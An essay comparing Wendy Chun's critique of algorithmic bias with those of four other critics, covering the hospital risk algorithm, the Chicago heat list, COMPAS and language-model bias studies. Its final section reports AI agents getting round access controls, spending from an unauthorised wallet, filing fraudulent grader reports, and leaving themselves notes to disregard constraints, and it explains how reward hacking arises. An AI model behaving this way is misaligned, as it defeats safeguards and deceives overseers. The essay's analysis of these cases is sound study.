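# Wendy Hui Kyong Chun among the critics of algorithmic bias, and what her work means for AI alignment

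## Where Chun and four other critics find the source of discrimination

Algorithmic bias is a pattern in a computer system's results that unfairly disadvantages some groups of people. For example, a hiring program may score women lower, or a face-recognition program may fail on people with dark skin. Concern about it grew during the 2010s, as banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices began using machine learning to make or help make decisions.

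A machine-learning system derives its rules or predictions from recorded examples, called training data. Its developers choose an outcome to predict, called the label, and features that may bear on it. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the developers then apply the result to people whose outcomes are not yet known. Often one recorded feature serves as a proxy, or stand-in, for another that is missing or that the developers deliberately left out. In a segregated city, for example, a postal code can be a proxy for race. The label can also be a proxy, as when a police department wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests.

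Two research communities study the harm such systems can do. AI ethics deals mainly with discrimination, labour, surveillance and accountability. AI safety deals mainly with preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Alignment means making an AI system act in line with what its developers, users or society intend and value. The five critics compared here work on the concerns of AI ethics, and most of what their books imply for alignment has to be inferred.

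### Chun's *Discriminating Data*

Wendy Hui Kyong Chun is a media theorist who trained in systems design engineering and English literature. In *Discriminating Data* (2021), she accepts the common criticism that training data carry the prejudices of the people and institutions that produced them, but argues that prejudice also exists "at the levels of procedure, prediction, and logic". On this view, a developer could thoroughly clean the data and still build a system that discriminates, because the methods themselves rest on assumptions about who resembles whom and how far the past should determine the future.

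Chun's argument rests on four concepts. Correlation measures how far two quantities vary together, and it lets a system tie a person's future to the past of people who resemble them. Homophily is the network-science principle that similar people tend to connect, and Chun argues that building it into networks makes segregation look natural. Authenticity is her name for the pressure on users to reveal themselves online, which makes them easier to verify and predict. Recognition covers both the software that identifies faces and patterns and the political demand of groups to be recognised, and she traces how the two came to reinforce each other.

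She then sets out a programme of five steps:

1. Show how ignoring differences such as race amplifies discrimination, now and in the past.
2. Question the default assumptions beneath algorithms and data structures.
3. Work out when, why and how machine-learning predictions come true, given the past, present and future that the algorithms put in place.
4. Use existing AI systems to diagnose inequality, treating a discriminatory prediction as evidence of past discrimination.
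5. Draw on struggles for desegregation and equality to replace the segregationist defaults in networks and to devise different algorithms and ways of checking them.

The five steps are closer to a research agenda than to a set of instructions. Three involve investigation, the fourth uses a biased system for a new purpose, and only the fifth involves building something. Chun says she wants to understand the tools' limits and possibilities, and she declines to condemn them as inherently eugenicist.

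Chun writes that her views "strike a chord" with those of twelve writers she names, including Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Noble, Virginia Eubanks and Ruha Benjamin. She also uses three terms they coined ("weapons of math destruction", "algorithms of oppression" and the "New Jim Code") as names for the same family of predictive programs, though the terms refer to rather different faults.

### Four allies, four diagnoses

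O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. It opens with a school system in Washington, D.C., that scored teachers using a statistical model of their pupils' test results and fired those with the lowest scores, including one whom her principal and pupils' parents rated highly. Nobody could explain her score to her. O'Neil criticises models that are opaque, operate at scale and do damage. She adds that many of them get no feedback on their mistakes, since a school that has fired a good teacher seldom finds out. She finds the fault in how institutions build and deploy particular models, so she calls for audits of algorithms and for modellers to accept responsibility for what their models do.

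Noble, a scholar of information, starts *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) with a Google search for "black girls" that brought up pornography. The sociologist Jenny Davis, reviewing the book in Cyborgology's *Algorithms Everywhere* (2018), writes that Noble traces such results to commercial interests combined with existing ideas about race, class and gender, with whiteness as the default. Advertising gives a search company reasons to rank pages that have little to do with the welfare of the people named in the query. Noble therefore doubts that Google can be left to fix its own results. She wants public policy on search and publicly supported alternatives to commercial engines.

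In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Eubanks studies how the automation of public services affects poor people. She examines welfare applications in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles, and a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Indiana replaced much of its local casework with online forms and call centres, and the new system treated mistakes in an application as a "failure to cooperate". Eubanks reports that the state denied more than a million applications in three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before automation. She calls the result a digital poorhouse, after the nineteenth-century institutions that confined the poor. She traces the discrimination to a habit of policing poverty that predates the software, and argues that automation speeds up and hides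 this policing. She proposes that anyone planning such a tool first ask whether it increases poor people's control over their lives, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who are not poor.

Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton, gives the broadest diagnosis of the four. In *Race After Technology* (2019) she defines the New Jim Code as new technology that reproduces existing inequities but that people promote and see as more objective than the discrimination of an earlier era. The name plays on Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation in the American South. Some of these designs openly amplify hierarchy, many ignore social divisions and so copy them, and some set out to correct racial bias and make it worse. One of her smaller cases comes from a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri. His team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian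 English, and when he asked about African American English, his boss answered that Apple's products were for the premium market, a decision that didn't depend on a faulty dataset. Benjamin wants design that takes race into account from the start and collective refusal of technical fixes for social problems, and in her subtitle she calls for "abolitionist tools".

Benjamin's book has a section called "Race as Technology", and a decade earlier Chun had published an essay with almost the same title. In *Race and/as Technology* (2009), Chun proposed asking how race works instead of whether it is biology or culture. She argued that race is a technique for linking visible marks on the body to supposed invisible qualities, and that people use it even as it is used on them. Benjamin also calls race a kind of technology, one designed "to separate, stratify, and sanctify" injustice, though people also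 use it for their own ends. She attaches an endnote to the idea but does not name Chun in the sentence that introduces it, so the similarity alone does not prove that she drew on Chun. Chun uses the idea to shift debate away from what race is, while Benjamin uses it to examine products and the companies that design them.

### One algorithm, five readings

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers seldom get access to such a tool's inputs, outputs and objective. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had all three for one of the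 largest tools, along with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

The tool used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

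As a forecast of cost, the tool treated the two groups about equally. Write R for the risk score and Y for an outcome. The score is calibrated across the groups if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have, on average, the same outcome. When Y is cost, this nearly held: at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. When Y is illness, it failed. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The two results fit together because Black patients with the same number of chronic illnesses generated $1,801 less in costs a year. Obermeyer and colleagues trace that gap to unequal access to care and to the way the health system deals with Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to understate their needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced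 healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent if enrolment had followed the score alone and 29.2 per cent if it had gone to those with the worst predicted health. Changing the label, which is the outcome the algorithm is trained to predict, had a much larger effect. The researchers trained three new versions, again without race, that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on almost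 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The case has since become a standard test. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used it to show that a diagnostic method could identify the distorted label with data from only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) used it to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the label is a poor proxy.

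Benjamin published a reading of the study alongside it in *Science*. The other four readings below apply general arguments from the critics' books to the case and are not the critics' own statements about it.

In *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), Benjamin praises Obermeyer and colleagues for finding the mechanism but objects to their vocabulary. She writes that Black patients do not so much "cost less" as they are "valued less". Where the researchers mention Black patients' reduced trust in the health system, she points to the system's lack of trustworthiness. She imagines the tool at Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951, where it scores Henrietta Lacks, a Black patient with cancer, by her expected cost and sends her home. The real Lacks was treated in a segregated ward and died. Benjamin argues that segregated medicine produced the spending records on which such tools are later trained.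 Beyond a better label, she wants tools that measure how institutions produce risk, instead of the risk of individuals, so that the public can hold the institutions to account. The study's figures are consistent with that demand, since a new label changes who gets a place in the programme but not the $1,801 gap in ordinary care.

The tool meets O'Neil's criteria. It was proprietary, it belonged to a class applied to a large part of the population, and it kept sick people out of a programme meant for them. The study is also a model of the audit she asks for. But auditing works only if the auditor is free to question what the tool is meant to predict, because this tool would have passed an audit that measured the wrong quantity. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

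Following Noble, we can ask whose interest the target serves. Cost is what an insurer pays, and it is the easiest thing to get from an insurance claim, much as clicks are the easiest thing for an advertising company to count. The comparison supports Noble's diagnosis better than her remedy of public ownership. Obermeyer and colleagues report that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies build similar cost-predicting tools. On this evidence, public ownership would remove one motive for choosing cost but would not guarantee a better choice.

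Eubanks would start with the records. The Allegheny County tool draws heavily on data from public services, so families who rely on those services have long records and can look dangerous. The hospital's tool also depended on records, but there patients who had received little care looked healthy because their records were short. Both tools used a record of contact with an institution as a proxy for something about the person. Eubanks would also ask what it was like to be one of the patients the score passed over, which the study leaves out. Obermeyer and colleagues list barriers that poor patients face even with insurance, such as transport, child care and the demands of a job, but they take these from earlier research and interviewed nobody.

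Part of Chun's account fits this case well because the fault lay in an assumption, not in inaccurate data. The claims recorded real spending, the developers had left race out, and cost and illness do correlate strongly. But the developers assumed that the patients who cost the most need the most, and Chun's second step is to question assumptions of this kind. Her fourth step suggests using the flawed tool as a diagnosis, since its scores help to measure how much less the health system had been doing for Black patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020), writing from within statistics, take a similar position in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*. They cite this case to argue that most algorithms exploit crude correlations, which are often by-products of social relationships, and that fair prediction needs a model of the causes.

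Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label bias by changing the data, specifically the labels, without changing how they fit algorithms. If that is right, most of the harm in this case disappeared while correlation, prediction and the rest of the method stayed the same. A defender of Chun can answer that choosing what to predict is itself a matter of procedure and logic, whatever the researchers call it. That answer is fair, but it makes "procedure" broad enough to include a decision that a competent team can reverse, and it doesn't support the stronger claim that the statistical method is at fault. The case is good support for the weaker claim that clean data are not enough.

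### What Chun adds and what she leaves to the others

Chun traces discrimination to the history and mathematics of the methods themselves. Bea Wohl, reviewing *Discriminating Data*, writes that other writers cite contemporary examples of discriminatory technology, while Chun looks at foundational concepts. Chun follows correlation back to the eugenicists who developed it and homophily back to studies of segregated housing. She also expects her readers to learn the techniques, and the book includes five short illustrated lessons by the mathematician Alex Barnett on correlation, magnetic polarization, principal component analysis, Bayesian inference and linear discriminant analysis. The equations matter to her argument because supporting a claim that prejudice is in the procedure requires showing where it is.

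Beer (2021), in *Book Review: Discriminating Data*, notes that one of Chun's central claims, that correlations help bring about the actions they predict, was already an established position in critical data studies. He credits her with reviving it by placing it within a wider set of discriminatory practices.

The other four critics supply much of what Chun, as a historian of methods, cannot. Eubanks went to the places where people lost their benefits, and Davis calls her book one of the most rigorously researched she has read, noting that Eubanks hired her own fact-checker. Noble and Benjamin examine institutions such as the advertising company behind the search box and the product team that decides whose English counts. O'Neil founded an auditing firm. Chun's approach could have led an investigator to distrust the assumption that spending tracks need, but the investigator would still have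 needed the hospital's records to find the $1,801 figure.

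## Ignoring race and the measurement of fairness

The hospital tool did not use race as an input, yet it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. Many developers still treat leaving race out as a safeguard. In *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, the introduction to *Discriminating Data*, Chun calls this attitude "hopeful ignorance". She traces it to the 1990s, when enthusiasts for the early internet promised a bodiless space where nobody could see anyone's race. She rejects the usual name for the policy, "color blind", as an insult to people with impaired sight.

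### Chun's argument and the Chicago heat list

The argument's two premises are that a program without racial categories can still use race through proxies such as postal codes, and that such programs learn from the records of institutions that have treated racial groups differently. Chun cites the lawyer Rashida Richardson and others, who describe American police data as "limited and biased".

Neither proxies for race nor records of unequal outcomes would alone lead a program to repeat past discrimination. A program that could infer race from an address would have no statistical reason to use it if recorded outcomes did not differ by race. When outcomes differ because of past treatment, the program can use the proxies to tell the groups apart and continue the pattern in the records. Chun concludes that ignoring race preserves discrimination and also makes it look natural, since nobody entered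 race and the score seems to describe only the individual.

Chun also makes the stronger claim that ignoring race amplifies racism. For this to happen, someone has to act on the predictions and make matters worse. Her main example is the Strategic Subjects List, commonly called the heat list, which the Chicago police kept and later dropped. Homicides were rising, and the department wanted to identify the 420 people in the city most likely to kill or be killed, so that officers could visit those at the top of the list.

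The idea came from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had studied homicide in two mostly African American communities on Chicago's West Side. He found that a person's risk of becoming a victim depended partly on their distance from a victim in a social network. The police put likely victims and likely killers into one category. They also counted anyone ever arrested with a gun victim as having a "first-degree tie" to that victim, however old the arrest and whatever the person had done since. Race didn't need to be a variable, because Chicago is so segregated that people are mostly arrested with others from their own neighbourhood, and the research behind the list had started from Black neighbourhoods.

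Robert McDaniel got onto the list with a single misdemeanour conviction. Police had once arrested him on a marijuana charge with a childhood friend who was later shot dead. When officers came to his home, McDaniel worried that neighbours would take him for an informer, which could have endangered him and his family. Papachristos had noted good results from a different kind of warning, given to gang members in group meetings.

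Chun reports that RAND researchers who evaluated the list in 2016 found no reduction in homicides, while people on it became nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. She presents the arrests as an effect of the list. But arrests depend on what suspects do as well as on what the police do, so the list could also have picked out some people who were going to shoot someone. Either way, the programme was meant to prevent deaths, and it failed to do so while exposing the people on the list to more policing.

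Chun distinguishes race from racism, which is why she doesn't think the remedy is simply to find and delete the proxies. A proxy for race helps a program guess which group someone belongs to, while a proxy for racism records how institutions have treated that person, as an arrest in a heavily policed district does. Deleting postal codes might make someone's race harder to guess while leaving the arrest record unchanged.

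She applies the same distinction to face recognition. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition program, which wrongly matched 28 of them to criminals. People of colour made up 39 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress. More varied training data might correct such errors, but Chun objects that a program that recognised Black faces perfectly would still serve whatever policing its owner practised, and that the people on the heat list had already received too much recognition of that kind from the police.

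### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

Fairness by omission requires only that race be absent from the inputs. Two other common definitions look at results. Equal predictive value requires a "high risk" label to be right equally often in each group. Equal error rates require the program to make each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The mistakes are false positives, where the program labels someone high risk who does not reoffend, and false negatives, where it misses someone who does.

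The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Chun draws on a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica for her claim that COMPAS brought race in through proxies. The program considered the histories of friends and family, and screeners had to record whether they believed the defendant was a suspected or admitted gang member. Much of the wider argument was about whether a court should want equal predictive value or equal error rates. It generally can't have both when recorded reoffending differs between groups.

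The reason is arithmetical. Let *p* be the share of a group recorded as reoffending, *v* the predictive value of a high-risk label, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. The program correctly labels *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For the label to be right a share *v* of the time, it must also wrongly label *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v* of the group. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives

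false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same predictive value (*v*) and the same share of reoffenders missed (*m*) but different reoffending rates (*p*), their false-positive rates must differ, unless every high-risk label is correct or no reoffender receives one. For example, two invented groups of 1,000 defendants might both have a predictive value of 80 per cent, with 20 per cent of reoffenders missed.

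| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 | 40 |
| Not recorded as reoffending | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get the high-risk label as those in group B. A court could raise group B's false-positive rate to group A's 20 per cent by wrongly labelling 160 of group B's members high-risk instead of 40. The label would then be right only half the time in group B, but still 80 per cent of the time in group A. Leaving race out of the inputs does not resolve this conflict between equal false-positive rates and a label that is equally reliable for both groups.

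Chun's remarks on COMPAS concern what goes into the score, but her point about police records also applies to *p*. Courts rarely know who reoffended, only whom the police caught. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, and that the police catch all the reoffenders in group A but only two in five of those in group B. The records will then show the 50 and 20 per cent in the table, and 300 of the 800 people in group B recorded as non-reoffenders will have reoffended without being caught. Every measure in the table is calculated as if the records were accurate, so a developer could satisfy any of them without reducing the effect of unequal policing. Working out how much of an actual gap in recorded reoffending comes from policing requires evidence from outside the police records.

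Some data scientists objected to ProPublica's analysis, arguing that age and "dirty data" do more than race-based proxies to determine a COMPAS score. Chun answers that where the police patrol some areas too heavily and others too lightly, age at first arrest and dirty data are "arguably proxies for racism, if not race". This reply works well for age at first arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. It doesn't cover a defendant's present age, which policing can't change. If present age has the most weight, the objection still holds for that part of the score.

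### Testing the argument on language models

Researchers can rerun a language model's decision with only the defendant's race changed, which they can seldom do with a court's decision. They can also compare a model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text with the same model after the later training meant to align it.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how language models respond to a proxy for race when race itself is never mentioned. They gave twelve models, the newest a version of GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked what the writers were like. The adjectives that the models tied to African American English were closest to the stereotypes recorded in surveys of white Americans in the 1930s, and "lazy" and "stupid" were among the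 strongest for the older models. When asked openly about African Americans, the same models mostly gave favourable adjectives. The gap between the two sets of adjectives was widest in the two models trained on human feedback. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in an imaginary murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often. Appalachian English and garbled text did not produce the same pattern to the same degree, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain it.

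In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the pretrained and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black goes with a revolver and white with a wallet. Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment cut the share of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But it raised the share on implicit prompts from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where random pairing would give 50 per cent.

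Sun and colleagues then examined the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model. In the ambiguous prompts, the aligned version represented "black" and "white" mainly as colours, while the pretrained version represented both the colour and the racial meanings. They suggest that when the model does not represent race, its safeguards against racist answers don't switch on. To test this, they trained the aligned model on 431 examples, each consisting of an ambiguous prompt and an answer that treated the two words as racial terms. Biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 42.4 per cent, and biased answers to explicit questions also became less common. Making the model more sensitive to race therefore reduced its bias, as one would expect from Chun's argument.

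However, the result is narrower than the paper's title. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the larger aligned model still made the "biased" pairing 93.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as before. Some of what the test counts as racial bias may therefore be the old association of the colour black with bad things. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial, a defensible but broad criterion. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure dropped to 38.5 per cent, below chance.

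Evidence from hiring also suggests that race affects aligned models' choices when it is stated. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models applicant profiles for 177 occupations. The aligned models chose Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical White ones, and disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. In ten pairs of pretrained and aligned models, alignment made the advantage for Black candidates about five times as large. That advantage was tiny in the pretrained models, which barely responded to qualifications either, but alignment clearly increased it.

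These findings are compatible if alignment mainly changes how a model responds to explicit mentions of race, but not how it responds to dialect or an ambiguous word. Even this distinction isn't reliable. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Redirected, Not Removed*, based on seven newer models. But when they asked the models directly which group should get authority or resources, 98 per cent of the answers followed the stereotype, a higher share than on their indirect sentence-completion task.

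### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize when a difference between groups matters. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences. They built eight new benchmarks with 16,000 questions in total, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them alike. One question is which group a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to. The correct answer is Reform Jews, because American law allows a religious body that preference.

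Their first score, difference awareness, is the share of correct answers on the questions where groups should be treated differently. The second, contextual awareness, compares those correct answers with the times the model drew a distinction where it should not have. Of ten models, the two that scored fairest on older tests, at 0.95 or more out of 1, seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness, and sometimes led it to replace a correct answer with a false one. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

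Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models can recognise when different treatment is right but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether a question called for equal or different treatment and only then answer it. This method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 comparisons. But that score covers only the questions where "different" is right, so a model can raise it by drawing distinctions everywhere. In the first step, one Llama 3 model chose "different" at least 98.9 per cent of the time on every benchmark, when the correct share was half. At least in the smaller models, the two-step prompt seems to have replaced a default of equal treatment with a default of different treatment.

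All these scores need some caution. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) put the difference-awareness questions to 13 models in 22 formats, varying details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. In the median case, format accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in a model's difference-awareness score. The rest was random variation between repeated runs, so the figure doesn't show that format matters more than the choice of model. But changing the format also reordered the models' rankings, so small differences between their scores mean little.

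The closest parallel to Chun's argument is an experiment in which a model discards what people tell it. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), models guessed which of two urns a coloured chip came from, with the help of a report from another participant. Only the description of that participant changed. The reports were true 80 per cent of the time, but the models weren't told this and had to estimate it. An estimate of 50 per cent would make a report worthless to the model.

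GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason at length, gave a trust score of exactly 0.5, in effect discarding the report, to 46 per cent of participants described as Black and 9 per cent of those described as white. It often cited impartiality in its written explanations. Among the reports it assessed, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81, so an audit of those cases alone would have found no disadvantage. With the discarded reports included, the average was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants.

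Other models behaved differently. A larger OpenAI model discarded white participants' reports a little more often, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 discarded none. When Arnold and colleagues told the smaller OpenAI model to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded between 63 and 93 per cent of reports from every group, including participants with no description. When they showed models after each round whether the report had been true, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five model settings tested this way.

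Together these experiments support Chun's first premise, since dialect worked as a proxy for race, and they give good reason to doubt that an instruction to ignore race produces equal treatment. They involved no real defendants and can't establish anything about COMPAS or the heat list, which calculated scores from arrest histories and similar records. They also don't test her second premise, about what police records measure. The evaluation of the heat list is better evidence on that premise than prompting experiments are.

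### Galloway's objection

If ignoring difference and acting on it can both be wrong, Chun needs a way to tell when each is wrong. Galloway argues in *Big Bro*, a review of *Discriminating Data*, that she doesn't supply one. On his reading, she condemns technology companies for ignoring difference, condemns them more for sorting people by it in fine detail, and then recommends a life lived "with and in difference". "How to tell the difference?" he asks. He calls the book a moral tale because everything in it depends on a distinction between good and bad that Chun never makes.

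The best answer in Chun's own text is to judge a use of difference by what it does. She wants to ask "What do proxies do?" instead of whether they are good or bad. The Chicago case shows how this could work, because the same knowledge about social networks from Papachristos's research could support either group meetings or police visits to people's homes. Her distinction between race and racism also helps. Recording race to find out how an institution has treated people, as the researchers did with the hospital algorithm, is different from using race, or a stand-in for it, to predict what a person will do next.

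Angelina Wang and colleagues come closer to offering a rule. They separate questions of fact from questions of value, and ask anyone who writes a value-based test to state the value so that others can dispute it. They draw guidance on when to treat groups differently from the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Galloway had also named Rawls, but as an example of the liberal habit of ignoring difference that Chun attacks, because Rawls asks people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

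The heat list fails Rawls's principle because it brought the people on it more arrests and did not reduce killings in the city. But those results came in after the visits. Beforehand, the police could have said that they were protecting the likeliest victims, who were among the city's least advantaged people. Someone must also decide who is least advantaged, and the hiring results show that a system can favour one disadvantaged group while penalising another. Developers cannot yet leave that judgement to a model. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to notice differences more, the models identified more of the real ones but also drew more distinctions where none belonged. Galloway is right that Chun gives no test that a developer could apply in advance, but an auditor who has the results can still use her question about what a proxy does.

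## Chun and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

The hospital tool forecast costs and the heat list selected people for police visits, largely as their owners intended. AI safety researchers worry more about systems that act against their owners' intentions. Chun discusses that worry in *How to Destroy the World, One Solution at a Time*, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence = The Apocalypse", and explains it through the history of slavery.

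### The fear of a slave revolt

Chun writes that technology companies promised ordinary people machine servants that would act as the chauffeurs, assistants and advisers that rich people have. She takes from the philosopher Hegel the idea that masters depend on their slaves' work, so the more mastery they appear to have, the more dependent they are. Her example is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who needed software to communicate. He praised how well it predicted his next words and also warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

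She finds the same relation in the vocabulary of computing. "Robot" comes from the Czech word for forced labour, and Karel Čapek introduced it in a 1920 play in which the robots rebel and win. Engineers labelled circuits "master" and "slave", and Alan Turing jokingly called the women who operated the computers at Bletchley Park "slaves". Chun concludes that people fear the singularity, a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, because they treat technologies as slaves. She adds that people living with so much inequality can more easily picture humanity dying out than a world without injustice or capitalism.

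This is a persuasive account of why the robot revolt makes such a good story. It doesn't show whether capable AI systems will stay under control, since a fear can have a disreputable history and still be correct. Chun doesn't say outright that the danger is imaginary. That conclusion would follow from her history only if nothing else supported the fear, and safety researchers have an argument for it that doesn't involve masters or slaves.

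Their argument is about training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grading program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability *h*, that a cheat produces an acceptable-looking answer with probability *c*, and that the grader catches such a cheat, and gives it nothing, with probability *d*. On average, training favours cheating whenever

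*c*(1 − *d*) > *h*.

On an impossible task *h* is zero, so any cheat that sometimes works and sometimes escapes notice will earn more reward on average than honest work. The model doesn't have to want freedom to cheat. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wrote about such behaviour in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He sees reason to believe that OpenAI's graders had rewarded cheating they failed to notice.

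*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. In one of them, a government website blocked a model's request, and the model got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. In another case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In the latest case, on 6 October, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

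The hospital and wallet cases look more like too much devotion to a task than like revolt. The image of the rebellious slave therefore describes the danger poorly, and debunking that image does not remove the danger.

One case that fits the picture better is among the six reports that accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model in training that left notes for its own later work 27 times, with instructions to disregard its normal constraints. One note included an instruction to treat the user as an equal and "feel no obligation to be subservient". Language models learn from human writing, which contains many stories about rebellious robots, as well as prompts written to make chatbots drop their rules. The note's wording may have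 come from such writing, though that is a guess. If it did, the stories Chun describes have become part of the safety problem.

OpenAI reports these cases voluntarily and chooses which to publish, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. None of them threatened humanity. Whether such behavior could lead to catastrophe depends on what more capable agents with the same tendencies would do. Bengio drew that connection in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, also in September, arguing that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solution, yet are racing to make them more powerful.

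### Correlation and its eugenicist inventors

Chun also uses history to criticise statistics. Galloway quotes her reminder that British eugenicists, among them Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, developed correlation and linear regression. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children, so they needed to measure how strongly children resemble their parents.

Galton compared heights. If *x* is a parent's height and *y* a child's, both measured in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction is

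predicted *y* = *r* × *x*,

where *r* is the correlation between the two, a number from −1 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, a parent two standard deviations above average should have a child one standard deviation above. The same formula can predict a borrower's defaults from the record of earlier borrowers. It assumes that the relationship in the records will continue, and this is Chun's complaint. When correlation works, she writes, it makes the present and future match "a highly curated past".

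In her first chapter she finds further similarities between eugenics and big data. Both tie the past to the future through supposedly unchanging biological attributes, and both treat the world as a laboratory, most openly by monitoring the poorest communities. Both also promote segregation as the kindest answer to inequality. She also lists differences. For example, eugenicists focused on populations and national improvement, while current systems focus on individuals and their network neighbourhoods.

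But a method's origin doesn't determine how useful it is today. The correlation *r* is the same whether a trait runs in families because of genes, diet or inherited money. The eugenicists added the belief that biology was the cause, which isn't part of the formula. Obermeyer's team used statistics of this kind to show that the hospital tool understated Black patients' needs.

Chun accepts much of this, since she does not condemn the tools as inherently eugenicist. Her favourite example of good prediction is climate science, which relies on proxies and on some of the same matrix methods as recommender systems. She admires it because climate modellers publish forecasts in the hope that people will prevent them from coming true. On that view, how people use a prediction matters more than where the mathematics came from. The history can still help an auditor decide which assumption to check first,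 namely that a pattern in the records reflects something fixed about the people in them.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, also connect AI with eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, drives the race to build artificial general intelligence and descends from twentieth-century eugenics. Their claim is about the beliefs of founders and funders, while Chun's is about methods. Either could be true without the other, since a laboratory whose staff had never heard of longtermism would still use regression.

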